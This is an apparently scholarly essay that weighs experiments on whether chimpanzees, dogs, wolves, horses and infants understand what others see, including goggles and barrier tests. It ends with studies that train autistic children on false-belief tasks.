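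The human-reared chimpanzees also differed from the children after a delay of 48 hours, when the children copied fewer actions than on the immediate test and the chimpanzees copied more. In any case, Heyes doubts that copying requires any idea of minds. These studies are relevant to the begging problem because an ape's upbringing can amount to years of unrecorded training.

### Dogs, wolves and a person reading a book

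Pet dogs have a history of this kind too, and researchers disagree about how much it explains. In *Reevaluating canine perspective-taking behavior*, Udell and Wynne (2011) defend an experiment they ran with Dorey on dogs and on wolves that had known people from a young age. Two people called the animal's name at the same time, and it could approach either for food. One was paying attention to the animal, while the other, for instance, had her back turned or was reading a book.

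As a group, the wolves preferred the attentive person when the other had her back turned, and at least one wolf did so reliably in each of the three other conditions. Some dogs failed, and success depended heavily on why the second person could not see the animal. Udell and Wynne concluded that domestication is neither necessary nor sufficient for this sensitivity to human attention. In their view, an animal must get to know people during an early period of social development and later have experience of the particular cues in the test. A wolf and a shelter dog that have often seen people turn their backs, but have never seen anyone read, should therefore perform alike, doing well when the second person's back is turned and badly when she is reading a book.

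Ádám Miklósi and József Topál objected that the wolves had had extensive clicker training, in which a click signals that the animal has earned a reward. Udell and Wynne replied that the training was not extensive compared with an average pet dog's and had nothing to do with begging. Miklósi and Topál also thought their own comparisons of dogs and wolves were more valid because they had raised both the same way. According to Udell and Wynne, those animals had grown up in different houses and been to different places, and some had gone to formal training classes. At two months the wolves moved to a pack, where their caretakers visited once or twice a week, while the dogs stayed in people's homes. In some pointing tests, the dogs were indoors with a kneeling experimenter and the wolves were outdoors with a standing one.

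Udell and Wynne make the stronger case about rearing, but their own explanation suffers from the same lack of records. Roberts and Macpherson had suggested adding a person who looks back over her shoulder. Udell and Wynne answered that animals that had seen people do this should succeed and others should fail, and that it would be difficult or even impossible to estimate which animals had seen it. But if nobody knows what an animal has experienced, one can attribute any success to experience and any failure to the lack of it.

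A dog known to have lived with a keen reader may have learned either that people holding books don't hand out food or that people can't see through books.

The most impressive result in this dispute came from 15 dogs that took a version of the Knower and Guesser test. According to a 2003 summary by Cooper and colleagues, 93 per cent of them chose correctly on the first trial, so they can hardly have learned the answer during the test. Udell and Wynne could not find a full report of the experiment. They add that the dogs' earlier experience could explain the result anyway, since a dog may have learned to follow the pointing of whoever has just handled the food.

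Failures are no easier to interpret. Virányi and Range argued that a dog could reasonably think that anyone calling its name is paying attention to it, whichever way the person is facing. Such a dog might choose at random because it understood attention rather well. Wolves may fail for more basic reasons. In *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, Gácsi, Gyoöri and colleagues (2009) found that wolves took longer than dogs to make eye contact with the person pointing and struggled more with their handler. The wolf pups also bit the handler. A pup that fails while struggling or biting gives little evidence of what it understands.

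Later researchers have tried to equalise upbringing. *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation* describes a research programme in which dogs and wolves had equal contact with people. In *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves*, both species used an experimenter's communicative cues to find food, and pet dogs did no better than dogs living in packs. Living in a family home did not seem to help dogs on that task, although differences in breed, sex and age could have hidden a benefit.

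Reviews still describe the evidence differently. *Popperian Dogs* contrasts wolves with dogs, which are sensitive to human attention from puppyhood, and reports that some researchers infer an innate component. *Canine perspective-taking* points out that wolves are also sensitive to attention under some conditions, and that dogs respond best to what they have encountered at home. The disagreement is mainly about where the ability comes from. Settling it would not show whether a dog has a cue rule or a concept of seeing, because a cue rule could be inherited and a concept of seeing could be learned.

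### Young horses and human eyes

Young horses can be compared with adults, which have had more time to learn about people. In *The Responses of Young Domestic Horses to Human-Given Cues*, Proops, Rayner and colleagues (2013) tested 22 horses aged six months to nearly three years. They recorded which of two women each horse approached, the attentive one or the inattentive one.

The procedure avoided much of the trouble with training. The horses got no food on test trials, so those trials could not teach them the answer. They did need up to ten warm-up trials to learn to walk forward for food, but the two women who held out the food together were both attentive for some horses and both inattentive for the rest. The results did not differ significantly between these two groups of horses.

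When one woman had turned her whole body away, 17 of the 20 young horses that made a choice went to the other woman. When one had only turned her head away, 11 of 22 went to the other woman, and when one had closed her eyes, 11 of 21 did. Adult horses in an earlier study had used all three cues, so Proops and colleagues suggest that horses need considerable experience to learn the subtler cues. They doubt that immaturity alone explains the young horses' results, since horses develop quickly after birth.

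The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Young horses did significantly worse than adults only when the cue was whether the woman's eyes were open, and that difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). If experience gradually taught horses about eyes, we would also expect older youngsters to do better than younger ones. But five of the eight youngest horses chose the woman with open eyes, compared with three of the five in the middle group and three of the eight oldest that made a choice. These groups are too small to show much, and the horses came from nine places, so differences in rearing may have hidden an effect of age. Still, the study measured only the horses' ages, not their experience of people.

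A later study, *What drives horse success at following human-given cues?*, separated the two a little. Older horses followed human cues better, but horses that had spent longer with their main caretaker did not. The older horses may have met a greater variety of people, or they may just be less easily distracted.

Young horses can use human eyes as a cue in some situations. Proops and colleagues describe an experiment in which two-year-olds with little previous exposure to people learned to stay still on command. The horses then obeyed a stranger more readily when she was paying attention, and the direction of her eyes made a difference. Perhaps a command makes a horse more watchful than an offer of food does, or perhaps the training had taught these horses to watch eyes, so their success is ambiguous. The untrained horses' failure in the food test is also ambiguous, because nothing in that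 test may have led them to look at the eyes. Horses lack visible whites of the eyes, so the eyes may be a poor guide to what another horse is attending to. A horse could therefore understand attention without checking whether a person's eyes are open.

### Children as a check on the test

Children are the only new subjects whose understanding researchers can check by asking them. If children pass a test by thinking about what others see, that is some reason to believe that an ape with the same results is also thinking about what others see.

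The Knower and Guesser test did badly on this check in Povinelli and deBlois's 1992 study. Children who consistently followed the Knower were no more likely than the others to say correctly what the absent Guesser could see. If they had been reasoning that the Guesser couldn't see the hiding place and so didn't know it, they should have answered this question well. They may instead have been trusting the person who had stayed in the room, which an ape could also do.

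The finding is not conclusive. If nearly all the children had answered correctly, the groups could not have differed much. Those who did less well might have understood seeing but not its connection with knowledge. Young children may also act on something they cannot yet put into words. Still, the four-year-olds' better performance than the three-year-olds' only weakly supports the test, because memory, attention and the ability to work out what adults want also improve with age.

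Heyes therefore recommends giving each child a second test already validated as a measure of the same understanding. If the same children tended to pass both, there would be more reason to trust the first test, though an ape might still pass it in a different way from the children.

### Can seven chimpanzees stand for a species?

The strongest argument for testing new subjects applies when the original subjects fail rather than succeed. Boesch (2020), in *Mothers, Environment, and Ontogeny Affect Cognition*, argues that Povinelli's results apply to seven peculiar individuals, not to chimpanzees in general. Five were hand-reared orphans, and the other two had been separated from their mothers after their first year. They then grew up with peers, whereas a wild chimpanzee stays with its mother constantly until it is about ten. Boesch cites studies of several species in which early separation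 from the mother impaired learning and social behaviour.

He also doubts that such animals, which beg from a person with a bucket over her head, could cope with wild society. He reports that a low-ranking wild chimpanzee greets a dominant one calmly as long as the dominant answers with a peaceful look, but screams if the dominant refuses to look at it.

Povinelli replies that his chimpanzees had devoted caretakers, a varied environment and a rich social life, in which they deceived one another, formed alliances and followed one another's gaze. He adds that wild chimpanzees suffer disease, injury and infanticide, so life in the wild does not guarantee healthy development. He answers the suggestion that his animals were obviously damaged, but not the narrower point that their upbringing could have affected how they responded to human eyes.

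Boesch is right that one group's failure cannot show that no chimpanzee understands seeing, and a clear success in another population would be strong evidence against a general claim of inability. In an earlier article, *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?*, Boesch applied the same argument to people. By the age of four, most middle-class Western children pass a false-belief task, which tests whether they can predict what someone with an outdated belief will do. Children in some other societies pass much later, and some studies found no success even among older children. Comparing captive apes with Western children is therefore a poor way to discover what distinguishes the two species.

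Success in the wild would be as hard to interpret as success in captivity, because a low-ranking animal can see whether a dominant one looks peaceful and has had years to learn what usually follows when it doesn't. Povinelli proposes, as a thought experiment, giving his tests to wild chimpanzees, and asks whether they would improve and transfer what they had learned in the same way as his own chimpanzees. Nobody knows, and a wild adult would have to learn to beg from people through a plastic panel before it could take the tests.

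Comparisons between species need matching procedures as well as suitable animals. In the original Knower and Guesser experiments, chimpanzees learned to follow the Knower and rhesus monkeys did not. But Heyes points out that the Knower moved around the room after hiding the food only in the monkeys' version, which made it harder to remember who had been there. Clark et al. (2019) found the same kind of problem on a much larger scale. In studies where 2,534 dogs and primates had to use cues such as pointing to choose between objects, researchers had tested the two groups with systematically different procedures. The results could not show that differences in evolutionary history had caused the differences in performance, however many animals took part.

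### What a known history would add

Testing new subjects does rule out some explanations. New subjects can't have memorised the answers to particular test items, and a result that recurs in a new group is unlikely to depend on one animal's quirks. Researchers can also vary the order of tasks. In 1992 Povinelli and his colleagues trained four chimpanzees in one of two roles, pointing out where food was or following someone else's pointing. When the animals switched roles, three of the four did about as well as before, and the researchers tentatively suggested that they had taken the other's point of view.

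Heyes objected that the chimpanzees might have learned each role separately, helped by their everyday experience of pointing. With enough new animals, researchers could start half of them in each role. If both roles were easier to learn second than first, something about the first task must have helped. But the benefit might come from practice with the equipment rather than insight into the other's point of view.

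Controlling an animal's whole upbringing would go further. Proops and colleagues recommend testing horses from a standardised rearing environment, which would make it easier to separate age from experience. Researchers could raise two groups of foals in the same way, except that one group regularly met people who gave them food when their eyes were open but not when their eyes were closed. If only that group later preferred people with open eyes, the experience must have made the difference. But it could equally have taught the foals a rule about open eyes or what eyes are for. If both groups preferred people with open eyes, the experience would be unnecessary, but the foals might have an inborn preference or have learned something similar from other horses.

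Controlling an animal's history can rule out a specific learned rule by ensuring that the animal never had a chance to learn it. This is most useful when the two groups have seen people behave in the same ways and differ only in what they themselves could see, as in Heyes's proposal to compare how fast animals learn after wearing different goggles.

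## Tests that make subjects reason from their own experience

Povinelli and Vonk suggested a test to get round the logical problem. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over its head and can see nothing, then tries a blue bucket and can still see. Later it has to choose which of two people to beg from, one wearing the red bucket and the other the blue. Both buckets hide the wearer's face, so the chimpanzee can't choose by a rule about faces or eyes. It has also never watched anyone else wear either bucket, so it can't have noticed that people in blue buckets hand over food more often. If it begged from the person in the blue bucket, Povinelli and Vonk would be "highly confident" that it represented that person as seeing it.

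They set two conditions for any test of this kind. The visible cue must be arbitrary, such as the colour of a bucket, and the subject must never have seen how others behave when the cue is present. Povinelli's begging experiments did not meet these conditions. His chimpanzees had played with buckets, blindfolds and screens themselves, but they also had plenty of chances to learn how others behave when something covers their face or eyes.

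In a goggles test, a subject can tell what another sees only from its own earlier experience of looking through the same material. The name comes from a design that Heyes published in 1998. Heyes credited several others with the idea, and M. S. Novey had already used goggles in a study of infants for a 1975 Harvard dissertation.

### Red rims and blue rims

Heyes would begin by having chimpanzees wear two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. For half of the animals the red pair would be opaque and the blue pair translucent, and for the other half the reverse, so that a preference for one colour could not produce the result. From a distance, the two pairs would look different only in rim colour. To check this, she would try to train other chimpanzees to tell opaque from translucent goggles with rims of the same colour, which they should be unable to do.

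The chimpanzees would then learn the Knower and Guesser task, with a third person hiding the food. Once they reliably followed the Knower, the trainer who had stayed in the room, Heyes would add occasional unrewarded probes. In these, both trainers would stay during the hiding, the Knower wearing the translucent goggles and the Guesser the opaque ones. A chimpanzee with a concept of seeing should follow the Knower, whom it could identify only by the colour of the goggles' rims.

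Her second design compares how fast two groups learn, using one trainer at a time and two covered food wells. In training, the trainer either watches someone hide the food or has his back turned. He points to the food if he watched and to the empty well if he did not. When the chimpanzees have learned to follow his pointing in the first case and choose the other well in the second, he starts wearing the goggles. For Group Direct, he points to the food when he wears the translucent pair and to the empty well when he wears the opaque pair. For Group Reverse, he does the opposite. The rim colours predict where the food is equally well for both groups, so animals that treat them only as colours should learn equally fast in either. Animals that connect the colours with seeing should learn faster in Group Direct.

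The psychologist Gergely Csibra noticed that this design would mislead the animals it was meant to detect. A trainer who has not seen where the food is should point to it about half of the time. If he points to the empty well every time, he must know where the food is, so a chimpanzee that understands seeing would learn that seeing is irrelevant here. Heyes called the flaw "an absolute howler of a mistake". In her revised version, the unreliable trainer points at random, and both trainers appear together so that the chimpanzee can always follow the reliable one. In Group Reverse, a trainer in opaque goggles would still always know where the food was, but this is intentional, because chimpanzees in this group are supposed to find that their expectations are wrong.

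Other commentators worried that a chimpanzee might dislike being in the dark and come to dislike the colour that went with it. It might then avoid looking at the trainer in those goggles and follow the other one by default, which would look just like understanding. Heyes suggested replacing the goggles with viewing tubes and putting a kaleidoscope in the opaque one, which a chimpanzee might enjoy looking into but could not see through. She also adopted a proposal to add control groups that never look through the goggles. If these animals also learned faster in the direct condition, their own experience of the goggles could not be the reason.

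### A hard test for children

Deepthi Kamawar and David Olson tried a version of the first design with 24 children aged three to six, and reported the results in a reply printed with Heyes's article. A toy bear and a toy lion replaced the trainers, the children looked for stickers instead of food, and mirrored sunglasses served as the goggles. The children wore each pair for about half a minute. No three-year-old got three or more of the four test trials right, while about half of the older children did. A child choosing at random between the two boxes the animals indicated would do this well 31 per cent of the time, so even the older children's results are not impressive.

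The children's comments were more informative. Several of the youngest said that Bear couldn't see in the opaque glasses and then chose Bear's box anyway. A boy of nearly five explained that he couldn't see when he wore the glasses, and chose the other animal's box. Only about half of the children who passed standard tests of mental-state understanding passed this one, and Kamawar and Olson concluded that it demanded too much. A child has to remember which frame goes with which lenses, work out that the animal cannot see, infer that it does not know where the sticker is, and then ignore what it says.

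Csibra thought the test might be too strict for another reason. An animal might attribute mental states to others but not to itself, in which case wearing goggles would teach it nothing about anyone else. Heyes replied that people attribute mental states to themselves as well as to others, and that an animal like the one Csibra described was possible but there was no evidence for it. But she accepted the lesson from the children and recommended letting subjects try the goggles again shortly before the test.

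She also proposed a way to make failure more informative. A chimpanzee would first learn to follow a trainer who held the key to a locked box of food. It would then discover for itself that a can opener opens a tin but a brush does not. In the test, the food would be in a tin, and the chimpanzee would choose between a trainer holding the can opener and one holding the brush. If chimpanzees passed this test but failed the one with the goggles, it would be harder to blame that failure on the complexity of the procedure.

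### Infants and blindfolds

The first clear success came in 2008, when Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks tested eighteen-month-old infants. Their method was much simpler than Heyes's because the infants only had to look. One group got experience with an opaque blindfold, and another with a trick blindfold that looked the same from outside but was see-through up close. An experimenter then put on a blindfold, sat opposite the infant and turned towards an object on her left or right. Infants scored a point if they looked first at the same object, lost a point if they looked first at the other one, and scored nothing if they looked at neither. *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015), which adapted the method for chimpanzees, reports that over four trials the infants who knew the trick blindfold averaged 1.04 points and those who knew the opaque one averaged 0.12.

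The experimenter looked the same to both groups, so a rule about her head or face could not explain the difference. The infants must have used something they had learned from the blindfolds.

Atsushi Senju and colleagues (2011) combined the blindfolds with a false-belief task. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up study, summarises their experiment. Infants of the same age wore one of the two blindfolds and then watched a film in which a woman saw where an object was hidden and put on a blindfold. The object then disappeared from the scene. An eye tracker recorded where the infants looked when the woman was about to search. Those who had worn the opaque blindfold looked towards the object's old place, as if they expected her to search there, but those who had worn the trick blindfold did not.

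Kano and colleagues report several objections from Heyes. The infants who knew the opaque blindfold may have found the one in the film more distracting, and so missed the removal of the object. They would then have looked at its old place because they themselves thought it was still there. The blindfolds may also have resembled cloth that the infants knew from home, where they could have learned by watching people how they behave behind such cloth. Or the experimenter may have acted slightly differently when she introduced the two blindfolds. The first objection is the most serious because it explains the whole result without assuming that the infants reasoned about the woman.

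### Chimpanzees with masks and boxes

Chimpanzees have done less well. Vonk and Povinelli (2011) reported a pilot study using buckets with opaque or see-through visors, and found no sign that chimpanzees understood which person could see. But as Heyes points out, they tested only two or three animals for 16 to 24 trials each, so they could easily have missed a modest ability.

Karg and colleagues ran two larger experiments at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. In the first, 25 chimpanzees learned about two masks shaped like hand mirrors, one opaque and one with a see-through fly screen. For eight minutes, an experimenter put toys and fruit in front of the chimpanzee and moved one of the masks between its eyes and the objects. The experimenter then held that mask in front of her own face and turned towards one of two toys with cameras above them. On a second day, each chimpanzee repeated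 the procedure with the other mask.

The chimpanzees looked where the masked experimenter was facing in about 60 per cent of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. In the first four trials, those that knew the see-through mask scored 1.69 on the infants' scale and those that knew the opaque mask scored 1.00. This difference is in the right direction, but it could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared across all the trials. Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow a gaze too quickly and automatically for it to reflect what they think another can see. This would be especially likely in a forest with snakes, where looking takes little effort. The explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the experiment is a poor test of whether chimpanzees understand seeing.

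In the second experiment, an experimenter sat between two boxes of food and pulled the food away if she saw a chimpanzee reaching for it, so the chimpanzees had a reason to care about what she could see. In training, both boxes had transparent lids and she turned towards one of them, so the chimpanzee had to take food from the other. Eighteen of the 19 chimpanzees learned this, after an average of six sessions of twelve trials.

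In the main test, one box had an opaque lid and the other had a lid made of fly screen. At the start of each trial, the experimenter propped both lids open and held a peanut behind each. The chimpanzee could see the peanut through the screen but not through the opaque lid. The experimenter then closed the lids. Once they were closed, the screen looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the experimenter could still see through it from hers. She sat facing straight ahead and looked down between the boxes, so neither her posture nor her gaze could show the chimpanzee which box to avoid.

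The chimpanzees chose the truly opaque box more often than chance (p = 0.036). They did about as well when the other lid was visibly transparent, and they showed no preference when the experimenter left the room. Karg and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees had used their own experience of the lids to work out what the experimenter could see.

The effect was small, though, and the chimpanzees chose the concealed route only about 56 per cent of the time. In the test with the screen, ten of the 18 chose the opaque box on more than half of their 24 trials, compared with the seven or eight expected from guessing alone. In the control, where the experimenter left the room, the chimpanzees chose between an opaque lid and a transparent one, so the experiment does not show whether they would have avoided the screen with nobody there.

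Learning during the test is a less likely explanation. Only the opaque box ever yielded food, so the chimpanzees could have learned which lid to choose, but they did no better in the second session than in the first.

### A cloth barrier and a false belief

Kano and colleagues tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and four orangutans in Japan and Germany. They covered a wheeled frame with white cloth and decorated it with red and green tinsel so that the apes would not mistake it for an ordinary barrier. One version was opaque. The other was made of layers of mesh that an ape could see through from close up, but the two looked identical from a distance. An experimenter spent about five minutes showing each ape one of the barriers, moving food and other objects behind it while the ape watched. Each ape got a short reminder on the day of the test.

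All the apes then watched the same film. An actor sees an ape-like character called Kong hide an object in one of two boxes, then hurries behind the barrier. Kong moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it. The actor comes back and reaches towards a point between the boxes for six seconds. An ape that thinks he could not see through the barrier should expect him to search the first box, where he last saw the object, whereas an ape that thinks he watched everything should not expect him to search either box.

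The researchers measured how long each ape looked at each box during the six seconds. The apes that knew the opaque barrier looked longer at the first box than at the second (p = 0.019), while the others showed no preference. The difference between the two groups was also statistically significant (p = 0.033).

These results are based on 30 apes, because the other 17 looked at neither box. The researchers also recorded which box each ape looked at first, but found no effect. In the group that knew the opaque barrier, seven apes looked first at the box where the actor had last seen the object and six at the other. Kano and colleagues point out that total looking time has given more consistent results in studies of people too. But using two measures makes a positive result by chance more likely, and a common correction would require a p-value below 0.025 for the difference between the groups.

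The study deals well with most of Heyes's objections to the infant experiment. The two groups of apes paid equal attention to the barrier and to the object's movements, so distraction is an unlikely explanation. The apes did not normally see this kind of cloth, and at each site one experimenter performed the same actions with both barriers.

In an easier version of these films, the actor sees the object move to the second box and misses only its removal. In the harder version, which Kano and colleagues used, he misses the move as well. They report that attempts to repeat the original findings with infants and adults have mostly succeeded with the easier version and failed with the harder one. In some of the failures, people looked more at the second box, where the object had last been. Anyone who habitually looks where an object last was will seem to understand the actor's belief in the easier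 version but not in the harder one. This habit can't explain the apes' success because it would have led them to the wrong box. Their result also agrees with an earlier experiment by the same group, in which the actor left through a door instead of hiding.

Senju's experiment used the easier version, so the infants could have looked at the correct place out of habit. But only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked there, and habit should have affected both groups. Habit would therefore explain the difference only in combination with something like Heyes's point about distraction.

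These successes are a couple of results with p-values just over 0.03, and they would be much weaker evidence if many similar experiments had failed and gone unpublished. Heyes suggested that researchers may have run other goggles experiments with animals and not published them because the results were negative. She thought it equally possible that few had tried, since the method is technically demanding and easier methods produce results that journals are eager to publish.

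### Learning about the barrier instead of the mind

Even a large and reliable effect would have more than one explanation. A chimpanzee with a red bucket over its head can't find fruit or avoid walls. It might learn that nobody can do anything useful with a red bucket on, and beg from the person wearing the blue one because she is more likely to hand over food. It would be judging someone else from its own experience of being unable to act, without using any idea of seeing.

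Meltzoff and Brooks anticipated this explanation. They argued that infants in their study learned "a psychological affordance, not a simple physical or motor affordance". An affordance is something that an object allows one to do. For the bucket test, this reply is only an assertion of what the experimenter would like to establish. It is more convincing for the experiments with masks, lids and cloth, because the apes in those experiments mostly watched someone move objects behind the material. An opaque mask between a chimpanzee and a toy hid the toy but did not make the chimpanzee clumsy, so the chimpanzee had little experience of being unable to act that it could apply to the experimenter.

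A harder objection is that the subject may learn something about the material and nothing about itself. An ape that climbs along a branch without breaking it may expect the branch to hold another ape of the same size. It uses its own experience to predict what will happen to the other ape, but it has learned only that the branch is strong. Similarly, a chimpanzee that sees a peanut through a screen may learn that the screen does not block a line between eyes and objects. If it already expects rivals to defend food when nothing blocks the line between their eyes and the food, it will avoid the box with the screen.

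Csibra made this point in 1998 by comparing seeing, understood this way, to the physical relation between a camera and the things in front of it. A person can work out what a camera will record without supposing that it has a mind, and a chimpanzee could work out which trainer to follow in the same way. In his view, seeing is a mental concept only if it refers to a relation through which someone comes to know or represent something. Heyes replied that her test was about whether chimpanzees understand that vision connects a person mentally with an object, not whether they understand knowledge or belief. Her reply makes the claim more modest but does not address the comparison with the camera.

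Lurz and the psychologist Josef Perner later proposed more explicit versions. According to Heyes, Perner's rule is that a person will deal successfully with a target if any object between his eyes and the target is transparent, and otherwise will not. Lurz explains how a chimpanzee could use its eyesight to sort barriers into opaque and transparent without thinking about seeing, just as it can find out that a stone is hot without a theory of touch. It classes a barrier as opaque if it remembers that there is food behind it but does not see the food, and as transparent if it does see the food.

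This objection shows that Povinelli and Vonk's two conditions prevent the chimpanzee from having a ready-made rule about blue buckets or red rims, but not from discovering that a blue bucket is transparent and adding this fact to a general rule about lines of gaze. The comparison between Group Direct and Group Reverse has the same weakness, since an animal that had sorted the goggles into opaque and transparent would find the direct arrangement easier to learn, whether or not it had a concept of seeing.

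Heyes accepts that Lurz's account is coherent but denies that it is a good reason to reject the test. She argues that nobody has produced independent evidence that animals think of transparency in this way, or outlined a practical experiment that could produce it. Until someone does, the objection shows only that the evidence underdetermines the theory, as it does throughout science. She suggests that experimenters could try to distinguish the two hypotheses using screens with different properties.

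The proposal is less far-fetched than she implies, since chimpanzees do treat transparent and opaque barriers differently, though she is right that a possible explanation isn't automatically a probable one. Karg and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which chimpanzees followed a person's gaze to an object in about 60 per cent of trials when the person looked through a window, but in only about 30 per cent when an opaque barrier stood in the way. It remains open whether chimpanzees also have an idea of seeing, and the idea of a barrier that blocks a line could explain most of the result of the goggles test without it.

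Karg and colleagues also reply that the lid they used as a screen looked opaque to the chimpanzee when it chose. To know that the experimenter could see through the lid, the chimpanzee might have had to imagine how it looked from her side, which would resemble Flavell's Level 2. But the chimpanzee could also have remembered seeing the peanut through the lid a minute earlier, and continued to treat the lid as transparent even though it looked different once closed.

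Kano and colleagues themselves offer a revised behaviour rule for the cloth barrier, and accept that their experiment does not exclude it. An ape could expect people to look for a thing in the last place to which they had an unblocked line of sight, and could have learned from its own experience whether the barrier blocks such a line. Kano and colleagues point out that a simple rule about what the actor did could not explain the result, because every ape watched the same film. To use the revised rule, an ape must learn a property of an unfamiliar object, recognise the object in a film, and combine that property with what it expects of people, which is flexible reasoning even if it is not reasoning about minds.

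### Beliefs and something like beliefs

The film raises another difficulty, because Kano and colleagues were interested in false beliefs as well as seeing. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill have proposed that people have, from infancy, a simple system that records where an agent last encountered an object and keeps that record even if the object moves while the agent is away. A subject using such a system would therefore expect the actor to search the first box, without representing a belief in the full sense.

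Apperly and Butterfill's proposal can be tested because the simple system they describe should fail when an agent is wrong about what an object is rather than where it is. Kano and colleagues recommend testing apes with this kind of mistake. Success would be evidence of something richer than a record of locations, but failure would leave open how to classify the simple system. Heyes notes that its main concepts all refer to observable relations between agents, objects and places, so this "minimal" mind-reading looks like a kind of behaviour-reading.

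### Seeing without a direct line

Lurz also helped run an experiment meant to answer his own objection. *Chimpanzees gesture to humans in mirrors* (2017), by Lurz, Krachun and colleagues, uses a mirror to separate seeing from direct line of gaze. An experimenter looked away from a chimpanzee but could still see it in a mirror. The chimpanzees made significantly more visual gestures when the experimenter could see them than when the experimenter could not, even without a direct line of gaze. A chimpanzee that relied only on direct line of gaze would have had no reason to gesture more when the experimenter could see it in the mirror.

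The researchers suggest that the chimpanzees were drawing on their own experience of mirrors. Lurz suggests that a chimpanzee that has seen things behind it in a mirror may infer that the experimenter can do so too (Brooklyn College, 2019). In the same article, he says that chimpanzees make visual gestures "when and only when" an experimenter sees them. This goes further than the published finding, which is that they gestured more often.

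Using a mirror removes the direct line of sight but brings back an older problem, because if a person can see a chimpanzee in a mirror, the chimpanzee can usually see the person's eyes there too. An animal that gestures whenever it sees eyes turned towards it could therefore behave in the same way without inferring anything from its own experience. Mirrors also fit Povinelli and Vonk's conditions less well than coloured buckets do, since a reflected face is hardly an arbitrary cue.

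The two kinds of test have different weaknesses. In the goggles test, the material hides the eyes, so a rule about visible eyes is useless, but an animal could succeed by learning which materials are transparent. In the mirror test, there is no direct line of sight, so a rule about transparent materials is useless, but the eyes may be visible, and an animal could rely on that. An ape that passed both would need either a separate rule for each or one idea that covers both, such as seeing. Giving both tests to the same animals would therefore be more informative than repeating either one, as long as the apes passed the goggles test more clearly than they have so far.

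## Teaching autistic children to pass tests of mental-state understanding

Children, unlike chimpanzees, can often explain their answers, so training studies with them ought to show more clearly whether teaching produces understanding. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tried to teach autistic children to work out what other people believe, hoping to make social life easier for them. These studies concern only this skill. An autistic child who finds it hard to predict what a mistaken person will do still has beliefs and feelings, and may care a great deal about other people's.

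### Sally, Anne and the ball

The usual test uses a short story acted out with dolls. Sally puts her ball in a box and goes away. While she is gone, Anne moves the ball to a basket. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her ball. The correct answer is the box, because Sally did not see Anne move the ball. The experimenter also asks where the ball really is, to check that the child has followed the story.

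Anne has to move the ball because otherwise a child could answer correctly by saying where the ball is, without thinking about Sally. Once the ball has moved, Sally's belief about its location is false, so psychologists call this a false-belief task. Another version uses a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets. The child expects sweets, finds a pencil, and then has to say what a friend who hasn't looked inside will think the tube contains.

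In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith found that 80 per cent of the autistic children they tested could not correctly predict someone else's belief, while most comparison children with lower mental ages could (Ozonoff and Miller, *Teaching Theory of Mind*, 1995).

A correct answer is harder to interpret. Swettenham (1990) points out in *The Autistic Child's Theory of Mind* that a child could pass by choosing the container where the ball is not, or the one where Sally first put it. A child could follow either rule without any idea of what Sally thinks.

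### Forty-eight rounds on a computer

Swettenham trained eight autistic children, eight children with Down's syndrome and eight typically developing three-year-olds on a computer version of the story. The three groups had similar verbal mental ages, averaging a little over three and a half, and every child had failed all the false-belief tests before training. Each child played 48 rounds over four days. Text on the screen explained where Sally thought the ball was and that she hadn't seen Anne move it. If the child chose wrongly, Sally explained that she thought the ball was where she had left it.

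By the last session, the autistic children and the three-year-olds were right in nearly every round. The children with Down's syndrome learned more slowly. All eight autistic children then passed the computer story without the explanations, and the same story with dolls. Psychologists call this near transfer, because the new test closely resembles the training.

The far-transfer tests required an idea of false belief but used different stories. One was the Smarties task, and another used a cornflakes packet with an orange in it. In the third, the experimenter said that a boy called Tom thought it was sunny when it was raining, and asked whether Tom would put on his T-shirt or his raincoat. None of the autistic children passed any of these tests, while five of the eight children in each of the other groups passed at least one. Swettenham concluded that the autistic children had learned an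 algorithm for the Sally and Anne story instead of the concept of false belief.

His 1996 article on computer training reported the same pattern. Wellman, Baron-Cohen and colleagues (2002), in *Thought-bubbles help children with autism acquire an alternative*, quote its suggestion that the children may have learned always to choose the container without the ball. The 1990 results make it unlikely that they used that rule. After training, all the children also passed control rounds in which Sally's belief was true. The rule would have given the wrong answer in those rounds unless the children could tell them apart from the false-belief rounds. The rule "choose the place where Sally left it" works in both kinds of round, but it doesn't help with the test that uses a tube of Smarties. The computer nearly stated this second rule whenever a child made a mistake.

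The story about Tom is the most revealing test because the child didn't have to work out what Tom believed, only what he would do about it. But a child who answered only three of the story's four versions correctly was counted as failing. No comparison group practised something else, so practice at the tests may also explain some of the other children's gains.

### Teaching a principle instead of a story

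Ozonoff and Miller tried a broader approach with autistic boys aged about eleven to sixteen. Five boys attended 14 weekly sessions, and four others whose schedules did not fit formed the comparison group. The first half of the sessions covered conversation and other social skills. In the second half, each boy guided a blindfolded trainer through a maze and had to describe obstacles the trainer could not see. The trainers then taught the principle that people know only what they have seen or heard about, and the boys acted out stories that illustrated it.

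The tests used new stories, some about what one person thinks another person thinks. The trained boys' average score rose from 5.8 to 9.2 out of 13, while the other boys' average stayed at 6.5. With only nine boys, the difference in improvement was not statistically significant. One boy gained eight points, almost half of the trained group's total gain.

Hadwin, Baron-Cohen and colleagues (1996), in *Can we teach children with autism to understand emotions, belief, or pretence?*, taught the three topics separately. The children learned to pass tests about emotions and beliefs. They did equally well with unfamiliar materials, and still did so two months later. But they did not improve on topics they had not been taught, and their pretend play did not develop significantly. Hadwin and colleagues suggest that the children may have been using rules without understanding the concepts.

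That conclusion may be right, but the lack of progress on other topics is weak evidence for it. A child could come to understand what makes people happy or sad and still have no better idea of what they believe. Different tests of the same concept, like Swettenham's, are more informative.

### Drawing thoughts as pictures

Autistic children who fail false-belief tasks often do well on a similar task in which they say where an object appears in a photograph after someone has moved the object. Several researchers therefore tried teaching them to think of beliefs as pictures in the head. In one study, experimenters slotted photographs into a manikin's head. Seven of eight children learned to say where Sally would look, but during training none could consistently say what she thought.

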